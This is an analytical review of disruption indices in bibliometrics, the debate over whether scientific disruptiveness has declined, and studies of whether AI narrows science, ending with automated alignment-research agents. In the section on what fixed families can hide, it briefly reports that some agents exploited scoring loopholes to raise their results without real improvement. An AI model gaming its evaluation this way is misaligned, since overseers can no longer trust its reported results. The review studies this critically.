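A newer variant of the index measures whether disruption lasts. Researchers selected highly disruptive papers with the ordinary index, then checked whether later work had displaced them, according to the Chinese news report *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”* (王, 2026). They applied this "persistent disruption" score to more than 11 million papers by scientists with careers of over 40 years. The chance of producing a persistently disruptive paper rose from about 1% early in a career to about 2.2% after 40 years, while the chance of producing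 an ordinarily disruptive one fell. Sam Arts, who studies innovation at KU Leuven, cautioned in the report that a paper's survival in a citation network is not the same as the lasting influence of its ideas. Senior scientists also get more citations and media attention, which may keep their papers in circulation.

### The reported decline

Wu, Wang and Evans extended the index from patents to scientific papers in 2019 and found that small teams tended to disrupt and large teams to consolidate. In 2023, Park, Leahey and Funk calculated it for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, counting citations for five years after publication. The average index fell by around 90% between 1945 and 2010. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, note that a policy paper on restructuring US research funding has since cited the result.

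In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues argued that missing references explain most of the decline. A bug in the plotting software had removed 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with the highest score, 1, from the 2023 study's histograms, although the averages still included them.

In SciSciNet, an open citation database, 97% of the papers scoring 1 had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues checked the original documents for random samples of 100 such papers and 100 such patents, and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did cite earlier work. As the databases improved over the decades, records with missing references became rarer, so the average score fell. When Holst and colleagues removed all papers and patents scoring 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially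 for patents.

The original team's own figures suggest that these records strongly affect the average. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025) reports that 4.3% of the papers in its main database, Web of Science, score 1, and that the average score is 0.040. If both figures describe the same papers, the 4.3% alone add 0.043 to the average, and the other papers together lower it slightly.

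Park and colleagues replied that a decline remains after correcting for missing references. They added Holst and colleagues' correction, a separate term for papers without references, to their statistical model. The predicted score fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, about 63% of the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

They also used SciSciNet's own scores, which leave out papers without references. The average paper's percentile rank fell by 15.5 points, compared with a change of 13.2 points in the age of cited works and growth of 28.0 points in team size. The percentile drop is less impressive than it sounds because most papers have nearly identical scores, a problem that doesn't affect the fall of 0.082. In a sample that other researchers examined, the middle half of papers scored between −0.005 and 0, so a shift of a few thousandths could move a paper many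 places in the ranking.

Park and colleagues also criticized the quality of the critics' data. About a fifth of the SciSciNet records that they could match to another database were not research. They included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books, which have no references for a database to omit. Such material fell from 40% to 8% of the sample between 1945 and 2010. Web of Science included 48 of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked by hand, and it recorded references for 45 of those 48.

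This weakens the evidence from SciSciNet. But the 972,161 papers scoring 1 came from Web of Science, and removing them flattened the trend there too. Removing them all may go too far, because some founding papers, such as Dennis Gabor's on holography, really do have no references, as Park and colleagues point out.

The two sides also disagree about a simulation that shuffles citations at random but keeps each paper's number of references and citations. Holst and colleagues found that the average score fell almost exactly as it did in the real network, so random citing would have produced the same decline. Park and colleagues answered that shuffling leaves nₖ nearly unchanged, because the older works keep their citations, so the two averages were bound to look alike. With the variant that drops nₖ, the average score still declined in the real network but stayed flat in the shuffled one.

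The flat line is weak evidence, though, because after random shuffling among millions of papers, a work and the papers that cite it will almost never share a reference. The variant would then be close to 1 in every year, even if citation habits had changed.

### Longer reference lists

*The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (Petersen et al., 2023) attributes the decline in disruption scores partly to reference lists getting longer. Suppose a topic has 100 earlier papers, and each new paper cites five of them at random. A later paper that cites one of the new papers, along with five of the 100 at random, has a 77% chance of citing none of that paper's references. If every paper cites ten of the 100 instead, the chance falls to 33%. The average score, calculated without nₖ, would drop from 0.54 to −0.34 even though the ideas had not changed.

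Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli re-examined the trend in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2025). The Economist (2026) reports that in this reanalysis disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. The paper's 2024 preprint also describes work by Macher and colleagues, who found many citations missing from the 2023 study's patent data. After they restored these, disruption increased in several areas of patenting central to information technology.

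In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Park, Leahey and Funk, with two co-authors, respond to Petersen and colleagues. They point out that the reanalysis covers 1995 to 2015, after the steepest part of the decline, and that it excludes papers with fewer than ten references or more than 1,000 citations, which may remove disruptive work. They are right about the period, but this doesn't show how much of the earlier decline came from longer reference lists.

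The same inventory collects 105 studies of trends in disruption, and the large majority report a decline. Many of these use the same formula on overlapping databases, so they could share the same errors. The few studies that avoid citations provide more independent evidence. One used the text of US patents and found that average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others report declines for car models, recorded music and Japanese woodblock prints. These results make a real decline in some kinds of innovation more plausible, but they can't show how much of the fall in scientific papers' scores is real.

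*Nature* published Holst and colleagues' critique and Park and colleagues' reply on 12 August 2026. The critique's title says data errors "can partially drive" the decline, a milder claim than the one in the preprint's title. But VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, says almost the entire decline disappears after correction, though it adds that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, Park's business school, says a large decline remains.

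Curry and Waltman blame closed data for much of the confusion. Park, Leahey and Funk were not allowed to share the Web of Science records, so the critics had to use a different database, and outsiders can't easily check either side. In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that there were signs of a possible compromise but no full resolution.

The 90% figure looks unreliable as a measure of how much less disruptive science has become. A smaller decline probably remains, but nobody has convincingly separated it from changes in how authors cite.

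### Tests against expert judgement

The decline matters little unless the index measures disruption. Early support came from a survey by Wu, Wang and Evans, which *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025) reanalyses. Twenty scholars in about ten fields gave 190 responses naming disruptive and consolidating papers. Their choices matched the index for every paper they named as most disruptive and all but six of those they named as most consolidating. The disruptive papers scored 0.21 on average, within the top 1% of all papers. But the scholars were choosing extreme cases, so the survey provides little evidence about whether the index can rank ordinary papers.

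Bornmann, Devarakonda and colleagues tested the disruption index and its variants on 120,179 biomedical papers from F1000Prime, an expert recommendation service with tags such as "new finding". They expected papers with tags for newness to score higher. DI₅ did slightly better on this test than the other variants. The original index also can hardly separate most papers from one another, because its scores had a standard deviation of only 0.013 around an average of −0.007.

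In *Convergent validity of several indicators measuring disruptiveness with milestone assignments*, Bornmann and Tekles (2020) tested disruption indicators against a list of milestone papers published by the editors of *Physical Review Letters*. The list included 39 of the journal's 44,812 articles from 1980 to 2002. DI₅ matched the list best, ahead of the original index. The dependency indicator also did well when Bornmann and Tekles compared the milestones with similar papers.

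The editors chose the milestones at least ten years after the papers were published and may have looked at citation counts. Bornmann and Tekles therefore controlled for citations in most of their analyses. With only 39 milestones, a few unusual papers could change the ranking of the variants.

The least favourable result comes from comparing the index with authors' opinions of their own work. *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?* (Leibel, Tekles and colleagues, 2026) used a survey in which scientists in Norway each rated up to three of their papers. The final sample had 1,214 papers by 459 authors, who called 327 of them groundbreaking. These papers scored slightly lower on the original index than the others, and DI₅ showed almost no relation to the authors' answers.

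Leibel and colleagues had already guarded against missing references by keeping only papers with at least ten references in the database. In a stricter check, they also required ten citations and records for at least 75% of each paper's references. Both indices did worse in the stricter check, so poor data probably don't explain the failure.

Researchers may have overrated their own papers, but the analysis compared papers by the same author, which should cancel out any general tendency to do so. Another explanation is that important work seldom overturns earlier work. Leibel and colleagues cite a classification of 335 papers connected with *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year. In 77% of them, the researchers answered a known question in line with existing theory, and only 11% challenged the earlier literature, so even a perfect disruption index would miss most of these breakthroughs.

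Novelty also differs from disruption. A new method for an unexplored problem may displace nothing, while a better version of a known method may displace its predecessor without being very new. Leibel and Bornmann report two studies with conflicting results on which kind of novelty goes with disruption. Among highly cited classics, new methods had higher disruption scores than new theories. In a survey of authors, scores rose with theoretical but not methodological originality.

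### Seven indicators compared

Shibayama and colleagues made the broadest comparison in March 2026, testing the disruption index and six other indicators on the same two benchmarks. For the first benchmark, they asked authors about 2,226 of their own papers, taking each author's most recent paper up to 2018 or 2019. Of the authors they contacted, 9.3% replied.

Authors said whether the paper had created, discovered or explained something not previously reported, and the paper counted as novel if they said yes to any of these. They also said whether its information was unique or easily replaceable, and where it stood in the debate when it came out. For example, they could answer that it went against the mainstream argument or that there was no active debate on the topic. If there was no active debate, the paper counted as a new topic.

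The second benchmark was Nobel prizes. Shibayama and colleagues paired 684 papers by Nobel laureates with papers by other scientists from the same year, journal and subfield, then estimated how strongly each indicator separated the two.

The table gives results as odds ratios, where 1 means no relation. In the survey, each ratio compares papers one standard deviation apart on the indicator within their field. Shibayama and colleagues report the survey ratios for five of the indicators.

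| Indicator | What raises the score | Nobel paper | Author says novel | Author says hard to replace | Author says new topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption index | Later papers cite the work without its references | 6.72 | – | – | – |
| Phrase combinations | The paper joins phrases that nobody had joined | 5.60 | 1.13 | 1.37 | 1.02 |
| Phrase reuse | Later papers reuse a phrase the paper introduced | 2.72 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
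| New phrases | The paper introduces phrases | 2.52 | 1.13 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Reference combinations | The cited papers have dissimilar texts | 2.23 | – | – | – |
| Journal combinations | The cited journals rarely appear together | 1.39 | 1.17 | 1.32 | 0.96 |
| Distance from earlier papers | The text is unlike earlier texts | 1.36 | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.18 |

If the scaling is the same for the Nobel papers, 6.72 is a strong result. When two paired papers differ by one standard deviation on the disruption index, the higher-scoring one would be the laureate's about 87% of the time. For the same difference on the journal-combination measure, it would be the laureate's 58% of the time.

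The control papers were not matched on citations, and prize-winning papers are famous. Authors often cite a famous paper for a whole discovery without citing the work behind it, which raises nᵢ, so the index may be detecting fame as well as disruption. Shibayama and colleagues themselves call Nobel comparisons a weak proxy for novelty. The indicators were also tested on different subsets (354 pairs for the disruption index and 568 for the phrase indicators), so small differences between the ratios mean little.

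The indicators rank quite differently in the survey. Distance from earlier papers has the lowest odds ratio for Nobel prizes but the highest for authors' reports of novelty. It is also the only one of the five indicators in the table significantly related to new topics. Even its ratio of 1.33 is modest. If authors report that half of a field's papers are novel, the share would be about 57% among papers one standard deviation higher on this indicator.

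Indicators that need later data, including the disruption index, showed no clear advantage over those available at publication in matching authors' reports of novelty. For example, counting new phrases did as well as waiting to see whether others reused them (1.13 against 1.11).

Authors have a stake in how their own papers are judged, and those who replied may have been prouder of their papers than those who didn't. Still, they know what their papers contributed, and their answers don't depend on whether the papers later won prizes. Shibayama and colleagues conclude that no single indicator captures every kind of novelty and that performance varies by discipline. Existing indicators are especially poor at finding papers that contradict the mainstream, which one might expect the disruption index to find. The researchers recommend using several indicators and applying them to groups of papers,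 because the errors for single papers are large.

### Field averages and narrowing

Averaging the disruption index over a field reduces the noise in single scores, but the average doesn't measure diversity. A falling average means that later papers increasingly cite works together with the sources those works cite. This happens whenever researchers build steadily on existing work, whether in one direction or many.

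In one hypothetical field, ten groups each develop their own method for reducing chatbot flattery, and every paper improves on its group's previous one. For a typical paper, two later papers cite it without its sources, 18 cite it with its sources and 40 cite only the sources, giving (2 − 18) / 60 = −0.27. In a second field, everyone works on the same method until a better one replaces it. For a typical paper there, 18 later papers cite it without its sources, two cite it with its sources and ten cite only the sources, giving (18 − 2) / 30 = 0.53. The second field scores much higher on disruption, even though it has only one approach at any moment and the first has ten.

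*Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), a blog post on a paper by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors, describes a similar objection from the social sciences. Newig and colleagues argue that progress there is cumulative, and that a high disruption score usually reflects relabelled ideas, missing citations or subfields that ignore one another. If they are right, a field's average score could rise because its researchers read less of its literature.

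Narrowing could also raise or lower the average. If researchers crowd into one topic, more papers cite the same earlier works, so nₖ grows and every score moves towards 0. Since most papers score slightly below 0, the field's average could rise a little. If researchers also cite the same long list of standard papers, nⱼ grows and the average falls.

Growth in the number of papers also makes averages harder to interpret. One study in the inventory found that, among 41 million papers, the share with a positive score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. The average fell because other kinds of papers multiplied, so research may still be opening as many new directions as before.

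AI research is one of the exceptions in the inventory. Its disruption rose after 2014, although a separate study of AI patents found a decline over the past two decades. The rise could reflect a young, active field, or it could reflect neural networks displacing other methods so thoroughly that authors stopped citing them. In that case, the field would have become both more disruptive and less diverse, and only a count of the approaches in use would show the loss of diversity.

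The index would also give misleading scores to alignment researchers' forum posts, because a post without recorded references would score 1 as soon as one later paper cited it. Leibel and colleagues' requirement of at least ten recorded references would prevent this but would also exclude most of the posts.

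## Studies of whether AI narrows science as a whole

Researchers have applied several of these measures to millions of papers to test whether AI narrows science. The best-known result comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), which reported that papers using AI collectively cover a narrower range of topics than other papers. Bao and colleagues combined their survey of scientists with an analysis of published papers, and Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined computer science in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* scored papers individually and found more novelty in those that used AI.

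| Study | Papers | How it identifies AI | Baseline | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | 41.3 million in natural science, 1980–2025 | Classifier applied to titles and abstracts | Papers without AI in the same discipline | AI papers cover 4.63% less ground, and the papers citing them cite one another 22% less |
| Bao and colleagues | 38.9 million in medicine and social science, 2010–2025 | The same classifier, and the date of ChatGPT's release | The same fields in earlier years | Both fields' centres move, medicine's radius grows and then shrinks, and null claims become rarer |
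| Lu and colleagues | 7.2 million in computer science, 1990–2025 | The paper's topic | Computer science in earlier years | Keywords become more concentrated from 2017 |
| *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* | 1.1 million in all fields, 2004–2024 | Keyword search, then a language-model filter | A random sample of papers without AI | AI papers are 16.1 percentage points likelier to rank in the top tenth for unusual references |

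James Evans of the University of Chicago co-wrote the first three studies. The first two also use the same classifier and embedding model, so a flaw in either tool would affect both studies.

### Coverage

Hao and colleagues trained a language model, mainly on papers from AI journals and conferences, to recognise papers that use AI. They applied it to biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, but not to computer science or mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods. The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Many of these used techniques much older than chatbots, such as support vector machines, which sort data into classes.

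To check the classifier, three experts labelled each of 1,320 papers. Against their labels, it had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 means finding every paper that uses AI and flagging no others. It could be less accurate on the full collection, because the test sample presumably had a larger share of AI papers. A random 1,320 papers would include only about ten. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 400 of the papers that don't use AI, it would add about 100,000 false positives, a third of everything it flagged. Such errors would probably make the difference between the two groups look smaller rather than create one.

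To measure coverage, the researchers gave each paper an embedding of 768 numbers. They then drew 1,000 AI papers from a discipline, calculated the average position c of those papers, and recorded the distance to the farthest one:

knowledge extent = largest |pᵢ − c| over the 1,000 papers

The study drew 1,000 papers that used AI and 1,000 that did not, measured the extent of each sample, and repeated both draws 1,000 times. Equal samples matter because a larger sample is more likely to include a remote paper, which would increase its extent. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the over 200 subfields.

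The extent of a sample depends only on its most remote paper. If 999 of the papers were near-copies and the last was far away, the extent would still be large. Repeating the draws makes the figure steadier, but it still describes the most remote papers. More reassuringly, Hao and colleagues also compared the two groups by entropy, which depends on how all the papers are spread, and found the AI papers more concentrated.

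A harder problem is that the AI papers were chosen because they share a method, and any group chosen that way would probably look narrow. Biology papers that use electron microscopes, for example, might also cover less ground than a random sample of biology papers. Hao and colleagues compared citations to AI papers with citations to nanotechnology papers. A similar comparison of coverage would show whether AI papers are unusually narrow.

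According to the abstract, AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics studied by 4.63%. But like Tang and Yang's gap between AI and human ideas, this figure is a difference between two groups, not a fall over time. A random 1,000 papers from the whole collection would include seven or eight that use AI, so science's overall coverage would hardly change even if those few were identical.

Some of the gap may also arise because scientists tend to use AI on data-rich topics. Hao and colleagues found more AI use in topics whose papers often contain words such as "data" and "dataset", and the correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 from 2023. AI papers probably use those words often themselves, so a topic may look data-rich partly because many of its papers already use AI. When the researchers split topics into ten tiers by how often these words appeared, AI papers still spanned a narrower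 range than other papers in every tier, so the choice of data-rich topics is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Selection matters more for the individual gains. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as others, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Hao and colleagues then compared scientists who took up AI in their third year with others who had similar citations until then but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users received only 24% more citations a year. In a similar comparison of output, AI users were 10% ahead, so most of the raw advantage seems to reflect who takes up AI.

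### Engagement

The second headline result concerns whether the papers that cite a work also cite one another. If n papers cite the work and there are k citations among those papers, then

follow-on engagement = k / (n(n − 1)/2)

Engagement measures how often papers that cite the same work also cite one another. If 20 papers cite a work, and each cites two of the others on average, there are 40 citations among 190 possible pairs, so engagement is 21%. Hao and colleagues found that engagement was 22% lower for AI papers. They infer that AI draws researchers into "lonely crowds" around popular problems, where they duplicate work because they overlook one another.

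But engagement also falls as a work becomes more popular, because reference lists don't get longer to match. If 40 papers cite the work and each still cites two of the others, engagement is 80 of 780 possible pairs, or 10%. AI papers receive about twice as many citations a year as other papers. Popularity alone could therefore produce a gap of this size, unless the comparison matches papers by citation count.

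Low engagement can even be a sign of breadth. Cardiologists and botanists may both cite a paper on image recognition without having any reason to cite each other. Hao and colleagues' data fit this reading, since papers that cite an AI paper spread 3.46% farther from it than papers that cite a non-AI paper spread from that paper.

The evidence for duplicated work is also weak. Among pairs of papers that cite the same source, the closest pairs in which neither paper cited the other were 76.5% closer together than the closest pairs in which one did. But the sample had about ten times as many pairs without a citation between them, and the larger group will usually contain the closest pairs by chance.

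### A field as a circle

Bao and colleagues followed whole fields over time, which is closer to measuring narrowing. They embedded every paper in medicine and social science that OpenAlex lists for 2010 to 2025 and treated each field as a circle. Its centre in a given year is the average position of that year's papers. They then calculated

radius = average distance of the papers from the centre

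centre drift = distance between this year's centre and the 2010 centre

knowledge extension = this year's radius / last year's radius

A field can drift without narrowing. If half of its papers lie at position 0 on a line and half at position 10, the centre is 5 and the radius is 5. If 80% of the papers later lie at position 10, the centre moves to 8 and the radius falls to 3.2. If every paper instead moves three places to the right, the centre also moves to 8, but the radius stays at 5. The drift is 3 in both cases, but the field narrows only in the first. If the extension ratio falls from 1.02 to 1.01, the field is still spreading, only more slowly.

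Bao and colleagues report a pronounced drift after chatbots arrived, which was stronger in medicine than in social science. Medicine's radius grew at first and then shrank. They attribute these changes to language models, mainly because of the timing and because medical researchers use AI more.

In medicine, Covid-19 drew a great many researchers to one subject from 2020, and their return to other work would have changed both the centre and the radius even without chatbots. Shared chatbot phrasing could also have moved the embeddings closer together.

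Their other measure counts null claims, which are statements that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. A classifier checked every sentence of each abstract. On average, 74% of medical abstracts and 77% of social-science abstracts contained no null claim. That share had been falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, perhaps because of reforms such as registering studies in advance, and then rose sharply, more so in medicine. An older trend could explain a continued rise more easily than this reversal. AI could plausibly have contributed to the rise, because all 26 models in the survey proposed null hypotheses less often than the scientists did.

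Even so, the abstracts may have changed more than the research. A chatbot asked to make an abstract punchier may cut the sentence saying that a treatment made no difference, although the paper still reports it. Research takes time to reach publication, and Hao and colleagues found that the share of papers using AI kept growing at its earlier pace for a while after ChatGPT's release. So the sooner null claims became rarer after the release, the more likely it is that editing was responsible. Counting null results in the full texts would help to settle this.

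Bao and colleagues also simulated a field in which heavy AI use reduces net knowledge. They assumed that AI makes the errors of different studies more alike and suppresses null results, so the simulation shows what would follow from those effects but does not test whether they occur.

### Concentration in computer science

Lu and colleagues studied how AI attracts researchers as a subject, whether or not they use AI tools. From each abstract, they took the ten most distinctive words, those frequent in that abstract but rare in others from the same year. They counted how many papers had each keyword and calculated the Gini coefficient of the counts. The coefficient stayed roughly flat until 2017, when the transformer design for language models appeared, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years. Over the same period, AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40% to over 55%.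 Of the 918,862 moves authors made between AI, systems and theory since 1990, 54% were into AI.

Growth in the number of papers can raise this Gini coefficient by itself, because the calculation leaves out keywords that nobody used that year. Suppose one keyword always makes up 10% of the entries in authors' keyword lists and ninety others make up 1% each. In a year with ten entries, about ten keywords would appear once each, for a Gini close to 0. In a year with 1,000 entries, the first keyword would appear about 100 times and the others about ten times each, for a Gini of 0.09, even though researchers divided their attention the same way in both years.

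*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that five leading AI conferences published 12,026 papers in 2024, up from 1,206 in 2014, when one of the five did not take place. But computer science had also grown for decades before 2017 without any rise in the coefficient, which suggests that growth alone didn't cause the break. Drawing the same number of papers from every year would test this directly.

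Lu and colleagues also treated each noun in an abstract as an idea that could appear and die out. New nouns became more common after the breakthroughs of 2012 and 2017, then less common. The number of active nouns also fell below the ceiling their model predicted, and the gap was larger after the second breakthrough than after the first. The researchers see early signs of another fall since 2022.

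The latest fall is the least certain. A noun counts as active in a year only if at least ten papers use it that year and again the next. No noun could yet qualify for 2025, and a database copy from December 2025 would lack some of the 2025 papers needed to qualify a noun for 2024. The researchers say the period since 2022 is too short for a definitive claim.

Lu and colleagues found the same cycle in structural biology after the spread of cryo-electron microscopy, a non-AI technique for imaging frozen molecules. Crowding may therefore follow any very successful method. They accept that such convergence can be efficient but worry that it leaves too little variety for the next breakthrough. The break they identified came in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, so chatbots did not cause it.

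### More novel papers in a narrower field

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* compared 697,551 papers that used AI with 430,165 that didn't, which came from a random 2% sample of non-AI papers in each field. It excluded papers that only discussed AI. It used Lee and colleagues' ratio to identify the tenth of papers in each field with the most unusual combinations of references, which included 21.8% of the AI papers and 9.6% of the others. Adjusting for year, broad field, number of references and several other features widened the gap to 16.1 percentage points.

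After adjustment, AI papers were also 5.0 percentage points more likely to introduce a phrase that later papers reused. This result depends heavily on the adjustments. In the raw figures, AI papers were less likely to do so (20.6%, compared with 22.4% for other papers).

According to the study, the gain in unusual references may be largely mechanical, since applying AI to another field means citing both literatures. Differences between types of paper support this explanation. Papers that used off-the-shelf AI tools had the largest advantage in unusual references (19.1 points) but the smallest in new phrases (2.3 points). Papers that adapted an AI model to a problem in their field had a smaller advantage in references (12.0 points) and a larger one in phrases (10.2 points).

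A field can become less varied even as more of its papers count as novel by this measure. Suppose its 100 papers a year are spread evenly over ten topics, and ten of them have unusual reference lists. Some years later, 55 of the 100 papers use neural networks to classify cell images, and the other 45 are spread evenly over the remaining nine topics. The 55 papers all cite both computer-vision and biology journals, a combination that is still rare in science as a whole. At least 55% of the field's papers now have unusual reference lists, but its effective number of topics has fallen from 10 to 5.3.

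The studies disagree about whether AI papers open new areas of research. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI mostly automates established fields, and report that AI papers have lower disruption scores. The new phrases in adapted-model papers are some evidence that AI does open new areas, and so is Lu and colleagues' finding that AI research produced new nouns at a higher rate than the rest of computer science. Part of the disagreement may come from pooling different kinds of use. If Hao and colleagues measured coverage separately for papers that apply an existing tool and papers that adapt one, they might find the narrowness mainly in the first group.

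Some of the other disagreements may not be real. Bao and colleagues found that medicine expanded for a time, while Hao and colleagues found that AI papers in medicine were narrower as a group than other papers. Both can be true, because a small group of similar papers in a new area can make the whole field wider.

### AI use that papers don't reveal

All four studies detect AI use only when AI is a paper's method or subject. A physicist who asks a chatbot for a research question and answers it with a laser would count as not using AI. This kind of use is now common. In a survey of more than 600 scientists by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), *AI in Science*, nearly half said they used some form of AI every day.

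Researchers' private use of chatbots undermines comparisons between AI papers and other papers. If chatbots were steering everyone towards the same questions, both groups would narrow together and the gap between them might not change. Comparing a field with its own past, as Bao and colleagues did, could detect the narrowing but would mix the effect of chatbots with the effects of everything else that changed in those years.

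Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, looked more directly at what scientists ask chatbots by analysing over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists in a programme that gives academics access to ChatGPT. All three researchers are employed by, paid by or work with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. More than half of the average scientist's messages concerned reading or writing. But 68% of the scientists had sent at least three messages about exploring or refining research ideas, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

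According to 智东西, scientists supplied a specific question in about 35% of those messages, asked for help refining an existing idea in 36%, and asked ChatGPT to propose research questions in about 23%. The remaining 6% or so fitted none of these types. Liao and colleagues add that scientists often asked for proposals when exploring possible directions, but usually brought the idea themselves when developing a specific question.

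The 23% is a share of messages about ideas, not of scientists or projects that follow a chatbot's suggestion, since someone could ask for ten questions and use none of them. An automatic tool sorted the messages to protect privacy, and no person checked its labels. The participants had also signed up for the programme, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports both criticisms, along with research-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik's worry that AI ideas could concentrate research on the same popular topics. According to 许, Liao calls it an open question how many AI-generated ideas end up in papers.

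The study also surveyed scientists, some of whom expect AI to broaden their work. Of the 367 reasons respondents gave for expecting faster discovery, 14% were about exploring a wider range of questions, 23% about finding more promising ones, and 52% about finishing tasks sooner.

Which AI suggestions scientists choose to pursue will matter as much as the suggestions themselves. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Bao and colleagues found in their survey that scientists prefer ideas close to their own, and this preference will have more influence on what gets studied when there are more ideas than anyone can test. To separate the effects of the suggestions and these choices, researchers could ask authors where each paper's question came from and which alternatives they turned down, then compare the spread of the suggestions with the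 spread of the published papers.

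## Testing for narrowing in AI-assisted alignment research

Published papers rarely show which of their ideas came from an AI system. Two studies involving researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, give more direct evidence because they recorded the methods that automated alignment researchers proposed, including those that failed. Both followed teams of agents working on assigned problems for a few days, so they show how quickly such a team converges, but not whether alignment research as a whole is narrowing.

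### Nine agents and eleven families

Wen and colleagues had agents running Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. It is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A method's score is the fraction of the performance gap it closes between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers. Nine agents worked in parallel and shared findings and code through a forum.

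In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one team of nine agents had no guidance about where to start. In another team, each agent received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as to use interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal activity) or to think about reweighting the training data.

Claude then assigned each idea to one of eleven method families, including self-training (a model learns from its own predictions), data filtering, ensembles (several models combine their answers) and "other". At each step, Wen and colleagues calculated the entropy of the method families across the agents still working. If seven of nine agents are using self-training and two are using data filtering, the entropy is 0.76 bits, equivalent to an effective number of 1.7 families. If each agent is using a different family, the entropy is 3.17 bits, equivalent to an effective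 number of nine.

The undirected agents soon concentrated on a few families of methods, such as self-training, while the directed agents stayed spread out. The directed team closed 97% of the gap. Two researchers had closed 23% in seven days of tuning earlier methods, and the undirected team closed almost three times as much.

The entropy measure passed a known-groups test, but an easy one, because an agent told to use interpretability tools will start in the "model internal" family almost by definition. The stronger evidence is that the directed agents stayed apart later, when they were free to change course and could read one another's findings. But there was only one team of each kind. The confidence intervals also probably understate the uncertainty, because they come from resampling individual agents, which treats agents that share a forum as independent.

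The number of agents also affects the score. Nine agents that each picked one of the eleven families at random would average about 2.5 bits, and five would average about 2.0. Wen and colleagues plotted the entropy until fewer than five agents remained, so it could fall by about half a bit as agents finished, even if no agent changed its behaviour. Comparing each value with the random average for the same number of agents would remove this effect.

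### What fixed families can hide

Many of the agents' methods combine several techniques, so labelling each method with only one leaves out the others. One of the best methods trains a probe on the strong model's internal activity, favours training examples on which the probe and the weak model agree, refines the result with an evolutionary search, and averages 16 versions. Claude could reasonably have labelled it as model internals, confidence weighting, evolutionary methods or ensembles. If every agent adopted this method and Claude labelled it differently each time, the entropy would stay high even though the team had converged. Allowing several labels per idea would reduce the problem.

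The "other" family creates the opposite error. If agents invented five unrelated new approaches, all five would be classed as "other", and the entropy would drop even though the ideas had become more varied.

Family labels can also miss a shared shortcut. *Beneath the Diff* warns that automated research loops can settle on a few kinds of edit because these reliably raise the score, even when the underlying system has not improved. Some of Wen and colleagues' agents exploited such loopholes. One kept the best of many randomly varied training runs and used it to train the next generation of models. If agents in four different families all used this trick, the entropy would not reveal it.

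Claude both proposed the ideas and classified them. If it tends to label any method that reuses a model's predictions as self-training, both teams' scores would be worse, but the undirected team's might be affected more. Wen and colleagues noticed the same preference during development, when a large pool of specific ideas they had Claude write in advance leaned heavily towards self-training. Extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected it. Classifying the ideas with a second model from another company, and having a person label a random sample, would show how much of the pattern depends on the classifier.

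### Ten problems and 1,601 methods

The larger record comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), later retitled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. For each of ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (flattering users or giving in to their views), five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that would reduce it in a small model. Each method could use one GPU for about 30 minutes. The agents saw one another's results on a forum and a leaderboard, and each run lasted up to 48 hours.

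Across all ten failures, 56% of the 1,601 methods used supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), 28% used preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers), 14% used self-distillation, and most of the rest merged models. The effective number of training methods is 2.8. For sycophancy alone, 98% of the methods used the same type of training, giving an effective number of about 1.1. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation. The pooled figure is higher because different problems had different dominant methods, so an analyst who measured only the total would miss that the agents hardly varied their approach to any one problem.

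Some of the concentration came from the rules. Only two of the 1,601 methods used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which Chen and colleagues attribute to the 30-minute limit. The rules also banned training on answers from a stronger model, which is one reason 74% of methods drew on the small model's own answers. Human researchers under the same limits might also have converged on similar methods.

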